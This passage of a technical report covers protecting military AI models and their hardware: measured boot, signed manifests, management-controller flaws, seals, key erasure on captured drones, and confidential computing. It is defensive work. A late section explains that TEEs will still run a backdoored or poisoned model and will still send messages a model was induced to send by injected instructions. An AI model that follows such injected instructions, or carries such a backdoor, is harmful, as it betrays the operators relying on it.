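The NSA also warns against assuming that Secure Boot is on just because the disk is encrypted or the machine has a security chip. Each of these features can work without the others.

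### Measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved programs, but an administrator may also want to know exactly which of the many approved programs ran. Measured boot keeps that record. Before each program runs, the one before it computes its hash, known as a measurement, and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores boot measurements and protects keys. The TPM combines each measurement with what it already holds:

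new register value = hash(old value joined to the new measurement)

Software can add a measurement to the register but can't remove one or set the register to a value of its choice. A malicious boot loader can't erase its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran.

A toy example with small numbers shows the effect. In place of a real hash, it joins the digits of the old value and the new two-digit measurement into one number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 0, and an attacker has altered the boot loader so that its measurement is 28 instead of 27.

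| Component | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 27 | 53 (from 4127) | 28 | 54 (from 4128) |
| Operating system | 65 | 30 (from 5365) | 65 | 33 (from 5465) |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 30 to 33. Loading the approved firmware and boot loader in the opposite order would give 43, so the register's value also depends on the loading order.

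In the toy version, an attacker could bring the register back to 30 by choosing an operating system with a measurement of 62. This isn't practical with a real hash such as SHA-256.

Register 7 of the TPM records the Secure Boot keys and lists, so a change to the allow list changes the register's value even if every program stays the same. The TPM can also sign its register values so that another computer can check them, which is one form of attestation.

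Measuring a program doesn't prevent it from running. A machine with measured boot but no secure boot will still start an altered boot loader, and someone has to check the register to find the evidence. The record also depends on the first piece of code being trustworthy, since that code takes the first measurement.

### Sealing a key to the measurements

Sealing makes the register's contents matter straight away. An administrator gives the TPM a secret, such as the key that decrypts the server's disk, together with the values the registers should hold:

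release the key only if current register values = values recorded at sealing

In the toy example, the administrator seals the disk key to the value 30. After a normal start, the TPM releases the key and the server can read its disk. After a start with the altered boot loader, the register holds 33, so the TPM does not release the key and the weights on the disk stay encrypted. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it either, because the key is in the original machine's TPM.

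The TPM can't distinguish an attack from an approved update, because both change the measurements. @IT reports that the new Secure Boot certificates unexpectedly sent some PCs into recovery mode, where the user has to enter a long recovery key for BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption system. Before an update, System A's administrators should seal the key to the values they expect afterwards, or suspend the seal for one supervised restart. They also need to keep a recovery key in a safe. Anyone who obtains it can read the disk regardless of the register values, so it needs as much protection as the weights.

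Administrators should check which registers the seal uses. The NSA notes that disk encryption can run regardless of Secure Boot's state, in which case an intruder could switch Secure Boot off and still get the key. Sealing also doesn't protect the key once the TPM has released it into the server's memory. Someone with tools and access to the circuit board may be able to interfere with the start-up.

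### Adding the weights, the settings and the system prompt

On an ordinary server, Secure Boot's checks end with the operating system and perhaps its drivers, so an intruder with administrator rights could swap the weights for a poisoned version without Secure Boot detecting it. The configuration file, which specifies the weights to load, the tools the model may call and the filters to run, needs the same protection as the weights. So does the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Deleting one line from either file could undo a restriction on System A as effectively as changing the model.

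The headquarters can extend the chain with a manifest, a short signed list of the hash of every file that makes up an approved version. Start-up would continue like this:

1. The operating system checks the signature on the loader, the program that starts the model. The loader should be part of a signed system image that nobody can alter while the server runs.
2. The loader checks the manifest's signature against a public key stored in that image.
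3. It compares the manifest's version number with a minimum held in the TPM.
4. It reads the weights, configuration and system prompt into memory, hashes those copies and compares them with the manifest.
5. It adds the hashes to a TPM register and starts the model from the copies it has just checked.

If any check fails, the loader should leave the model off, alert an administrator and offer the last approved version. In step 4, it has to hash the same copy it will use, because an intruder could otherwise swap the file between the check and the loading. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing adds a modest delay of 7 seconds for the 14-gigabyte model from the first section and a little over 8 minutes for a 1-terabyte model.

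| What the attacker changes | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Their hash doesn't match the manifest |
| The weights and their entry in the manifest | The manifest's signature fails |
| One line of the system prompt | Its hash doesn't match the manifest |
| The whole set, for an older approved set with a known weakness | The version number is below the minimum |
| The whole set, signed with a stolen key | The signature passes, but the TPM's value differs from the one on record |

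The last case is the reason to measure the files as well as sign them. Suppose the toy register stands at 30 when the operating system has started, and the approved model files have a combined measurement of 12. Joining the two numbers gives 3012, which moves the register to 5. A swapped model with a measurement of 13 would move it to 6, even if the thief had signed it correctly. The headquarters could seal the password for its message system to the value 5, so that a swapped model might run but couldn't send anything.

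One manifest should cover the whole set of files. If the headquarters signed each file separately, an intruder could pair this month's weights with last year's more permissive configuration, and every signature would verify. The headquarters should also run its own tests and then sign the manifest with its own key, because the supplier's signature, like a signature on a dataset, doesn't show that the contents are sound.

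These checks run only when the model loads. System A may run for months without a restart, and the checks won't detect an intruder who changes the weights in memory during that time. Scheduled restarts help a little. The manifest doesn't cover the archive of reports that System A searches, because the archive changes every hour.

### The second computer inside the server

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It can switch the server on and off, attach a virtual disk, open a remote screen and replace the server's firmware, all without involving the operating system. The controller runs its own firmware, which the server's Secure Boot doesn't check.

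Researchers at the company Lava found 36,872 of these controllers on the public internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them release data before login that can be used to work out a password, through a weakness public since 2013. About a third of the passwords looked recoverable. Even unique factory passwords weren't safe, since one large manufacturer's format allows about 141 trillion possibilities, which eight graphics processors could try in roughly an hour. The researchers confirmed the problem on two machines at an American company that rents out AI hardware.

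A guarded headquarters wouldn't put its controllers on the internet, but its internal network may not be much safer. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* describes 123 confirmed flaws in products from eight suppliers, which HD Moore of the security company runZero presented in August 2026. On the internal networks runZero sampled, the share of controllers an intruder could get into without cracking a password rose from about 12% to about a third once the new flaws were counted. The sample came from runZero's customers, who may not be typical. Several of the flaws let an attacker go on to run code on the server itself.

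In June 2025, the US agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's management controller software to its list of weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that no management controller had been on the list before. The flaw let a remote attacker skip the login, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives it the maximum severity score of 10. None of these accounts identifies a military victim.

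Controllers have their own checks on new firmware, and those can also fail. Ivanov (2025) reports that the manufacturer Supermicro fixed a flaw that let an attacker install altered controller firmware, but Binarly then found a way around the fix. A similar flaw bypassed the controller's root of trust. Buyers should ask for evidence that someone other than the manufacturer has retested any such fix.

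System A's administrators should replace every factory password, keep the controllers on a separate network that only a few people can reach, and add controller firmware to the list of approved versions. After any reset, they should check that the controllers are still on that network. Kerner explains that many servers share one network socket between the controller and the main machine, so a controller that loses its settings can reappear on the ordinary network.

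### Secure boot on a drone

System B's computing module follows the same principle with fewer parts. A typical module has start-up code built permanently into the processor and the hash of a public key burned into the same chip. It may have no separate TPM or owner-editable lists.

| | System A's server | System B's module |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a leaked key | Possible for the Secure Boot keys | Often impossible, unless the chip has room for spare keys |
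| Updates | Over the network, one server at a time | By cable between flights |
| Minimum version number | In firmware or the TPM | Often burned into the chip, so nobody can lower it |
| After a failed check | Another server takes over | The drone may lose its recogniser in flight |
| Physical surroundings | Guarded building | Possibly enemy territory |

The burned-in key may have to last as long as the drone, so the developers should keep its private half offline and use it only to approve a second key, which signs the everyday updates. If the second key leaks, they can replace it.

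Losing power halfway through an update could leave a drone unable to start. The usual protection is to store two complete copies of the software and weights. The update overwrites the copy that isn't in use, then the drone restarts from the new copy and runs a short test. If anything fails, the drone returns to the old copy. The minimum version number should go up only after the new copy passes the test. Otherwise, a faulty update would leave the drone with a new copy that doesn't work and an old one it is no longer allowed to run.

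Failed checks will mostly come from worn memory and bad cables, and even a low failure rate matters in a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 drones each start five times a day and that a stored copy has a 0.1% chance of being damaged at each start. On average, one start a day would fail across the fleet. If each drone stored two copies that failed independently, both would be damaged at the same start only about once in 1,000 days. The actual benefit would be smaller because a bad batch of memory chips could damage both copies.

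An enemy who can't get false weights accepted may damage the real ones instead, since a strict check would then ground the drone. Developers can limit the loss by keeping the recogniser separate from the flight controls. Similarly, on a UEFI machine, a blocked driver for one disk doesn't stop the machine from starting from another. If the recogniser's weights fail their check after a restart in the air, the drone should turn the recogniser off, tell the operator if the radio link still works, and keep flying and recording video for analysts to examine. It shouldn't run the unapproved weights, because a recogniser that fails to mark enemy vehicles could mislead a unit more than having no recogniser would.

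Commanders may ask for a way to override a failed check in an emergency. An override that works on every drone would be as useful to an enemy as the signing key. A signed permit is safer if it names one drone and one approved older version, expires after a day, and takes effect only through the cable on the ground. Most of the checking should also happen on the ground, because technicians who run the full start-up check before each launch will find most damaged copies while a replacement drone is still within reach.

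## Physical access controls and tamper-evident hardware

Secure boot checks the files a machine loads, but someone who can open the case may be able to read the disk without starting the machine, or interfere with the chip that does the checking. Guards, locks and seals keep such people away from System A's servers, or at least show that they were there. System B will sometimes come down on ground that the enemy controls, so most of its protection has to be built into the drone.

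### What an attacker gains by touching a machine

| Attack | Access and time | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying storage | The disk or memory chip, for minutes to hours | An ordinary computer, or a reader for soldered chips | The weights, if nobody encrypted them |
| Replacing a part | An open case, or a parcel in transit, for minutes | A part prepared in advance | Altered firmware that survives a reinstallation |
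| Attaching a device | A free socket, for seconds | A cheap commercial gadget | Remote control, or a way onto an isolated network |
| Disturbing a chip | The bare circuit board, often for days or weeks | Laboratory tools, and spare boards to practise on | A chip that skips a security check |

The last attack pushes a chip outside the limits within which it works correctly. A very brief disturbance to its power supply, for example, can make it skip an instruction. If that instruction would have rejected a bad signature, the chip runs unapproved software even though every key is still secret. Most attempts just crash the chip, so the attack suits someone who has captured the hardware and has weeks to work on it much better than a technician on a night shift.

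Attaching a device takes the least skill. The US research institute RAND (2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. It also cites ESET's count of 17 malware toolkits that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and almost half ran automatically when someone plugged the device in. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks find about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year. That is one person's figure, but it suggests that a headquarters shouldn't assume its own network is isolated.

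### From the fence to the server

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for guarding AI hardware. It is a draft for companies that expect attacks by the most capable states. Much of it will be familiar to armed forces because it borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material.

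The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. Sensors cover every entrance, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs an escort who stays with them throughout and logs what they do.

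An escort who can't tell one memory module from another won't notice a technician installing the wrong one. For System A, the escort should carry a work order that lists the serial number of each replacement part, and a second person should compare the list with what the technician installed. Administrators can then check the server's boot measurements, though these won't reveal a device that only eavesdrops.

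Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from the room and require staff to remove or disable the wireless parts of all equipment in it. Unused USB sockets need port locks, which are plugs that come out only with a special tool. These locks prevent careless use and slow down a visitor, but administrators should also switch off the sockets in the firmware.

Spare parts need a custody record, signed by everyone who hands over or receives a part, that notes its serial number and the state of its seal. If the record for a part has a gap, the headquarters should quarantine that part. The draft standard also calls for inspection by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests. It asks buyers to check a sample of new AI chips, for instance to confirm that they reject unsigned code. Sampling can expose a bad batch, but it will probably miss a single server that an intelligence service altered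 for one customer. Custody records should continue until the part is destroyed, since RAND lists companies that threw away hard drives with readable data.

Armed forces can follow some of this advice more easily than companies. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may be too weak against a major intelligence service. Militaries, however, already have security clearances. But staff can't build continuous walls around a headquarters in a tent or a requisitioned school, so they will depend more on guards and encryption.

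### RAND's security levels

The "SL5" in the draft's title comes from RAND, which grouped protections for model weights into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever a commercial cloud data centre already provides |
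| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, entry only with authorisation, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Constant guarding or locking, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

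A headquarters should regard SL3 as a minimum because SL2 doesn't address insiders. The threat from foreign intelligence services is a reason to aim for SL4 or SL5. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which are a more immediate concern near a front line than in a commercial data centre. No level fits System B after capture, when it has no guards.

SL4 also adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The time needed to steal a model over the network is then:

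time = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate

If outbound data is limited to 1 megabyte a second, transferring a 1-terabyte model out takes about 11.6 days, but a 14-gigabyte model takes only 3.9 hours. Thiergart and colleagues say that this limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the system has to send. It also doesn't prevent someone from stealing the disk.

RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, not on attempted break-ins. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels cover only the theft of model weights. An insider at a building that meets SL4 could still secretly replace the model with a poisoned one, although many of the same measures would make that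 harder.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to achieve it in a purpose-built centre that only runs finished models. Its operators would have to accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. These restrictions would be awkward for System A, which handles a constant flow of reports and messages. The proposed design still needs a prototype.

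The supplier's building matters too, because the supplier keeps a copy of System A's base model. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that is still roughly right, a spy would find it easier to steal the base model from the supplier than from the headquarters, and the headquarters should concentrate on guarding the fine-tuned weights, the archive and the messages, which only it has.

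### Seals and their inspection

A tamper-evident seal should show that someone has opened a case, but it won't stop them. It may be a numbered sticker across a seam, a plastic loop through a latch or an electronic device. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to open it and then restore or replace it so well that the inspector doesn't notice.

Defeating a tamper-evident seal is much easier than most buyers would expect. In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 kinds of seal, many of them in critical use, and learned how to defeat every one. Defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they worked. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to that time. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs, with a median defeat time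 of 43 seconds and a median cost of $5 for tools and supplies.

Given these times, even a five-minute guard response may be too slow unless an alarm or a locked door delays the intruder first. However, the figures come from specialists who had practised on each design, and newer seals may be better. The figures also measure how quickly an expert can beat a seal, not how often an ordinary inspector misses the signs of tampering.

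A headquarters can measure how often its inspectors detect tampered seals. Suppose a test team secretly tampers with 20 seals and the inspectors report 12 of them, a detection rate of 60%. If tampering stayed in place and each weekly inspection had an independent 60% chance of finding it, the chance of finding it within three inspections would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice the figure would be lower, because an inspector who misses a repaired seal once will probably miss it again.

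Inspectors are more likely to notice a replaced seal if they can compare it with a photograph of the original. An inspector who only checks that a sticker is present and intact would accept a new one with a copied number. Staff can photograph each seal when they apply it, including a random feature such as the pattern in a dab of glitter varnish, and keep the photographs where maintenance workers can't replace them. Spare seals also need to be locked up.

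### Sensors, meshes and zeroisation

Tamper-responsive hardware detects tampering as it happens, without an inspector. The simplest kind has a switch under the lid or a light sensor inside a dark case. Because an intruder might cut through the side, more secure devices wrap the sensitive parts in a mesh of very fine conductive wires. A small circuit constantly measures the current through the mesh, which changes if a drill or probe breaks a wire or connects two of them.

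The circuit then triggers zeroisation, which erases keys so that nobody can recover them. The device usually erases only the key and leaves the encrypted data alone, because a key may be only 32 bytes long and takes a tiny fraction of a second to overwrite. The sensors need a battery to work while the main power is off. A device should lose its keys when that battery runs down, but a badly designed one keeps them without protection, so a buyer should ask which happens.

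### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. NIST, the US standards institute, issues the standard, which has four levels. *Physical Security*, a guide from the chip maker AMD, summarises the tamper protection each level requires.

| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection |
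|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Also shows signs of tampering and hides its inner workings from view |
| 3 | Also has a strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, and erases unprotected keys at once if someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Also detects and responds to tampering anywhere on the enclosure |

AMD abbreviates these levels to SL1 to SL4, but they are unrelated to RAND's levels. A headquarters that keeps a Level 3 module in an unlocked room does not meet RAND's SL3.

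A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers only the cryptographic module. One of System A's servers might contain a certified module that protects the disk key, while the model's weights sit in the ordinary memory of an uncertified AI chip beside it. A seller who describes the whole server as "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" is therefore claiming more than the testing covered. Buyers should ask for the certificate, find out where the module's boundary lies, and check that the hardware and firmware versions match those on the certificate. They should also check its date because, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. That doesn't mean anyone has broken those modules, but new purchases should meet the current standard.

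### The landing on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the damaged aircraft landed at a Chinese base on Hainan island. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the Navy and NSA investigation that followed. The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, though one member recalled having only about 20 after the pilot decided where to land. The investigators thought 40 minutes was plenty of time to destroy or jettison everything sensitive.

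The crew failed to destroy all the sensitive data on board. Only one of the 24 people had ever taken part in an airborne destruction drill. There was no shredder, and the fire axe was too blunt to be much use. People stamped on laptops and bent them over chairs, which doesn't reliably destroy the data on a hard drive. They cleared the memory of the encryption devices, but two highly sensitive computers for analysing intercepted signals reached China with all their data and software.

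Much of the lost material shouldn't have been on the EP-3, including nearly a month's worth of top-secret keys that it didn't need for that flight. The military replaced that day's keys within 15 hours, but one worldwide key for checking GPS data had 250,000 users and took almost two weeks to replace. The investigators rated the overall damage as medium to low, but cautioned that nobody had a complete list of what was on board. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that officials had come to see the loss as more serious, but The Intercept points out that he didn't explain how the later evidence was connected to the EP-3.

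A Navy report covered by CBS News recommended regular destruction drills. A headquarters that may have to leave at short notice also needs these drills for System A, as well as an up-to-date list of every disk and key and a way to erase all the keys with one action. Replacing System B's weights takes longer than generating a new random key, because the new weights must be trained, tested and loaded onto every drone by cable.

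### Planning for the loss of a drone

Captures of uncrewed vehicles are now routine. Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and China seized a US underwater research drone in 2016. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian strike drone that finds its own targets, and identified its computer as a commercial Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The analysis shows that a captor can readily identify the hardware, but not whether anyone extracted the AI model's weights.

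The Pentagon's main public policy on tampering, Directive 5200.47E (2015), requires weapons programmes to use anti-tamper measures to protect "critical program information", the technology that gives US forces an advantage. It makes the Air Force responsible for coordinating the work. Each programme decides what qualifies, which could include a recogniser's weights. The detailed technical guidance isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The policy aims to prevent or delay exploitation, and even delay can be useful. If specialists need six months to extract System B's weights and the developers replace them every three, the captor will get an old version, although the new one may share some of its blind spots.

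A captor can't extract information that a drone doesn't carry, so System B should hold only what it needs: the current weights, the software to run them and the keys for one flight. It doesn't need training images, old video, keys for later flights or the private key that signs updates. Each drone should have its own storage key, so that a captor who extracts one can't unlock the others. Separate keys don't keep the weights secret, though, because every drone holds the same weights and the captor needs to unlock only one.

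Deciding when to erase the storage key means comparing two mistakes. The drone should erase it when:

p × C > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (C + F)

Here p is the chance that the enemy has the drone or soon will, C is the harm if the enemy reads the weights, and F is the harm if a drone that was never lost erases its key. If C is 20 times F, the drone should erase the key once p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. On the ground at the drone's own base, F is small because a technician can reload the key by cable in minutes. In flight, F may be large because a unit could lose its view of an enemy column.

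Even a sensor that misfired on 0.2% of flights would disable two recognisers a day in the fleet of 200 drones that each start five times daily. Loss of the radio link would be an especially bad trigger, because the enemy could then disable the whole fleet by jamming the link. A better rule would require two signs of capture together, such as a landing far from the planned site and no authorised contact for an hour. Opening the case should always erase the key, even during maintenance, because a mode that let technicians avoid this would also help a captor.

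Erasure won't work every time. If 20 drones come down intact and each has a 95% chance of erasing its key before anyone can extract it, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Once the enemy has read one copy, C falls almost to zero for every other drone with the same version, and erasing those keys achieves little until the developers issue new weights. Erasure therefore gives the developers time, which they should use to find what the current model misses before the enemy does.

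### Weights that are already in memory

Erasing the encryption key protects stored weights because a captor would have to guess the key, and a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, far too many for any computer to try. This works only if no other copy survives, so an evacuating headquarters must also take or destroy the recovery keys in its safe.

Erasing the key alone doesn't protect a running model, because its decrypted weights are already in working memory. System B should therefore erase the key first, which is quickest, then overwrite the weights in memory and switch off. A small backup battery would let it finish these steps if a crash disconnected the main one. Switching off without overwriting is less reliable, because memory chips can hold readable traces briefly after losing power, and for longer in the cold.

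System A's servers may hold readable weights continuously for months. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to cover an AI chip's processing cores and memory as well as the part that stores its keys. They also warn that the makers of today's commercial AI chips don't design against physical attacks. Until that changes, staff abandoning a headquarters have to shut down every server as well as erase its disk keys.

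## Confidential computing: protecting models and data while they run

Start-up checks and disk encryption leave System A's weights and reports readable in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect them by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### What a TEE isolates

Large models usually run in a protected virtual machine. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer but exists only as software, and one server can run dozens of them under a control program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read everything in the virtual machines' memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main systems for server processors, prevent both the hypervisor and the server's administrators from reading it.

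Neither system protects against software inside the virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that a TDX user has to trust the virtual machine's whole operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program instead, which leaves less software to trust but is harder to use with complex applications. An intruder who exploited a security flaw in System A's retrieval program would already be inside the protected area.

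Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes between the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the servers. If System A ran in a rented data centre, these would be the supplier, the headquarters and the data centre's operator. A TEE can stop the operator from reading the weights or the reports. It can also keep the weights secret from the headquarters and the reports secret from the supplier, if each can check what software is running inside it. It can't keep the service available, because whoever controls the server can switch it off.

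### How memory encryption works

The processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the processor creates when the machine starts and never reveals to the hypervisor:

stored value = encrypt(data, virtual machine's key, memory address)

Including the address in the encryption makes the same data look different at different addresses. But the same data written twice to the same address is stored as the same encrypted value. Someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory sees only encrypted values, but can tell when one repeats. If a location can hold only a few possible values, the eavesdropper may be able to work out which encrypted value represents each one.

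Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs avoided this weakness by varying the encryption on every write. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued them partly for performance reasons. The PC chips could also protect only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server versions can protect up to a terabyte (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). A model with 14 gigabytes of weights would not have fitted in the PC chips' protected memory.

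### Joining a protected GPU

Most of a large model's arithmetic takes place on a graphics processor (GPU), which is a separate device. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM and Ohio State University that appeared at a 2026 conference, traced how a protected virtual machine takes control of an Nvidia H100:

1. The GPU starts from code built into the chip and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
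2. The driver in the virtual machine and a small processor in the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU blocks the rest of the server from its memory and from most of its control settings.
4. The GPU signs a description of its firmware and settings, and software in the virtual machine checks it.
5. If the check succeeds, the user can declare the GPU ready for work.

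The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts each piece of data with one of the shared keys and puts it in an unprotected area that both can reach. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Nvidia GPU mode (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | The model and data on a GPU |
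| Data in memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable, but the rest of the server can't reach it |
| What signs the attestation | A key derived from a secret in the processor | A key that an Intel-signed program certifies | A key derived from a secret in the GPU |
| What it depends on | The processor and the virtual machine's software | The processor and the virtual machine's software | A protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor |
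| Physical attacks outside its stated protection | Tapping the memory connection | Tapping the memory connection | Opening the chip package to probe inside |

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's newer GPUs encrypt their memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the B200's memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the closely related B300 blocks access to its memory without encrypting it, as the H100 does. A buyer who expects an enemy to capture the hardware should get a written answer from Nvidia.

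Nvidia has published little about how the GPU works internally, so Gu and colleagues inferred much of their account by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. They found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. A hostile administrator could follow the sequence of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers also revealed their size. In protected mode, 99.78% of the GPU's control settings returned only zeros to an outside reader, but 1,042 still returned values, and nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of them do.

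The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia and concluded that the design protects most of the data but not always the information around it. They couldn't assess one of the six data routes, which carries traffic for CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, because the company keeps that code closed. They also tested only one GPU at a time. Yin and Wang found another gap in the B300, where several GPUs can share a protected job. Software on the untrusted side of the server sets up the links between the GPUs, and the customer can't yet include that software or its routing tables in an attestation.

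### Attestation and the release of the weights

Encryption in memory is of little use if the server's operator can load the weights into an ordinary virtual machine instead. The supplier can prevent that by delivering the weights encrypted and keeping the decryption key on a separate key server, which releases it only after attestation. For System A, the exchange would go like this:

1. **Fresh challenge.** The virtual machine asks for the key, and the key server replies with a long random number that it has never used before.
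2. **Signed measurements.** The processor signs a report containing hashes of the software it loaded into the virtual machine, the random number, and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. **Comparison with approved values.** The key server checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that nobody has revoked the certificates. It then compares every hash with a list of approved ones.
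4. **Release of the key.** The key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key, so that no other machine can open it.
5. **Start of service.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, sends them to the GPU over the encrypted channel and begins answering questions.

The rule for step 4 is:

release the key only if the signatures are valid, the number in the report = the number just sent, and every hash is on the approved list

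An out-of-date list can cause attestation to reject patched servers and approve vulnerable ones. Suppose version 4 of the GPU's firmware has a flaw and version 5 fixes it, but the key server still lists only version 4. A headquarters that installs version 5 can't get the key to start its model, while a server still running version 4 can. An administrator in a hurry may then add version 5 and leave version 4 on the list. That restores the service, but an intruder can reinstall version 4, pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the weights. Administrators should add the new version to the list before the update begins and remove the old one as soon as the last server has been updated.

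Closed networks are especially prone to this problem. Gu and colleagues describe how Nvidia's checking software gets approved values and certificate status from the company's online services. A classified network can't reach those services, so staff would have to bring in copies by hand, and someone would have to be responsible for replacing them.

If a key server reuses a challenge, an attacker can present old evidence. An intruder could record a report from System A on Monday, when its software was sound, replace the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. If the key server reused Monday's challenge number, every check would pass. Encrypting the weights' key for the virtual machine that made the report limits the damage, because the intruder would also need Monday's private key. Without that encryption, the altered machine would get the weights.

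Even a correct attestation exchange confirms the machine's state only at one moment, and the key server can't take back the key once the virtual machine has it. The server can refuse the next request, so a supplier that wants to keep some control can require the virtual machine to repeat the attestation every day and stop if it fails. The service would then also stop whenever the connection to the key server was down for more than a day.

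### Poisoned models and injected instructions

A TEE will run a poisoned model. Attestation, like a signature, checks only that the model's files are the approved ones, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was approved will pass. The processor will then protect the backdoor from interference, along with everything else in the TEE.

A TEE also does not block injected instructions. If the model follows a hidden instruction to send a message and the permission rules allow it, the protected software sends the message over a properly encrypted connection.

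Confidential computing can even make both problems harder to notice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a TEE loses debugging and tracing tools, because those tools would let an administrator look inside. Security staff investigating a strange answer therefore can't inspect the model's memory from outside. Instead, the headquarters needs approved software inside the TEE that records each prompt and tool request and sends an encrypted copy to the investigators. This software has to be installed before the first incident, because adding it later changes the measurements.

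### How much speed it costs

The GPU does its arithmetic almost as fast in protected mode as in ordinary mode. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for the main type of calculation on a B300. The delays come from moving data and commands between the virtual machine and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer on a B200, which makes the cost of one step of text generation easy to estimate:

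added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands per step, so the formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.3 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

The most independent figures come from two groups that used the older H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at Mozilla, rented an ordinary cloud server for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala, which makes tools for TEEs. Both pairs therefore have a commercial interest in the technology, but they published some of the worst results.

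| Test | Workload | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, model with 7 billion weights | First token 21.8% later, output 15.0% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, model with 30 billion weights | First token 27.8% later, output 17.5% lower |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering | Output 4–8% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Output 34–39% lower |
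| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, corrected software | Output about 1% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, long answers | Output about 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% slower |
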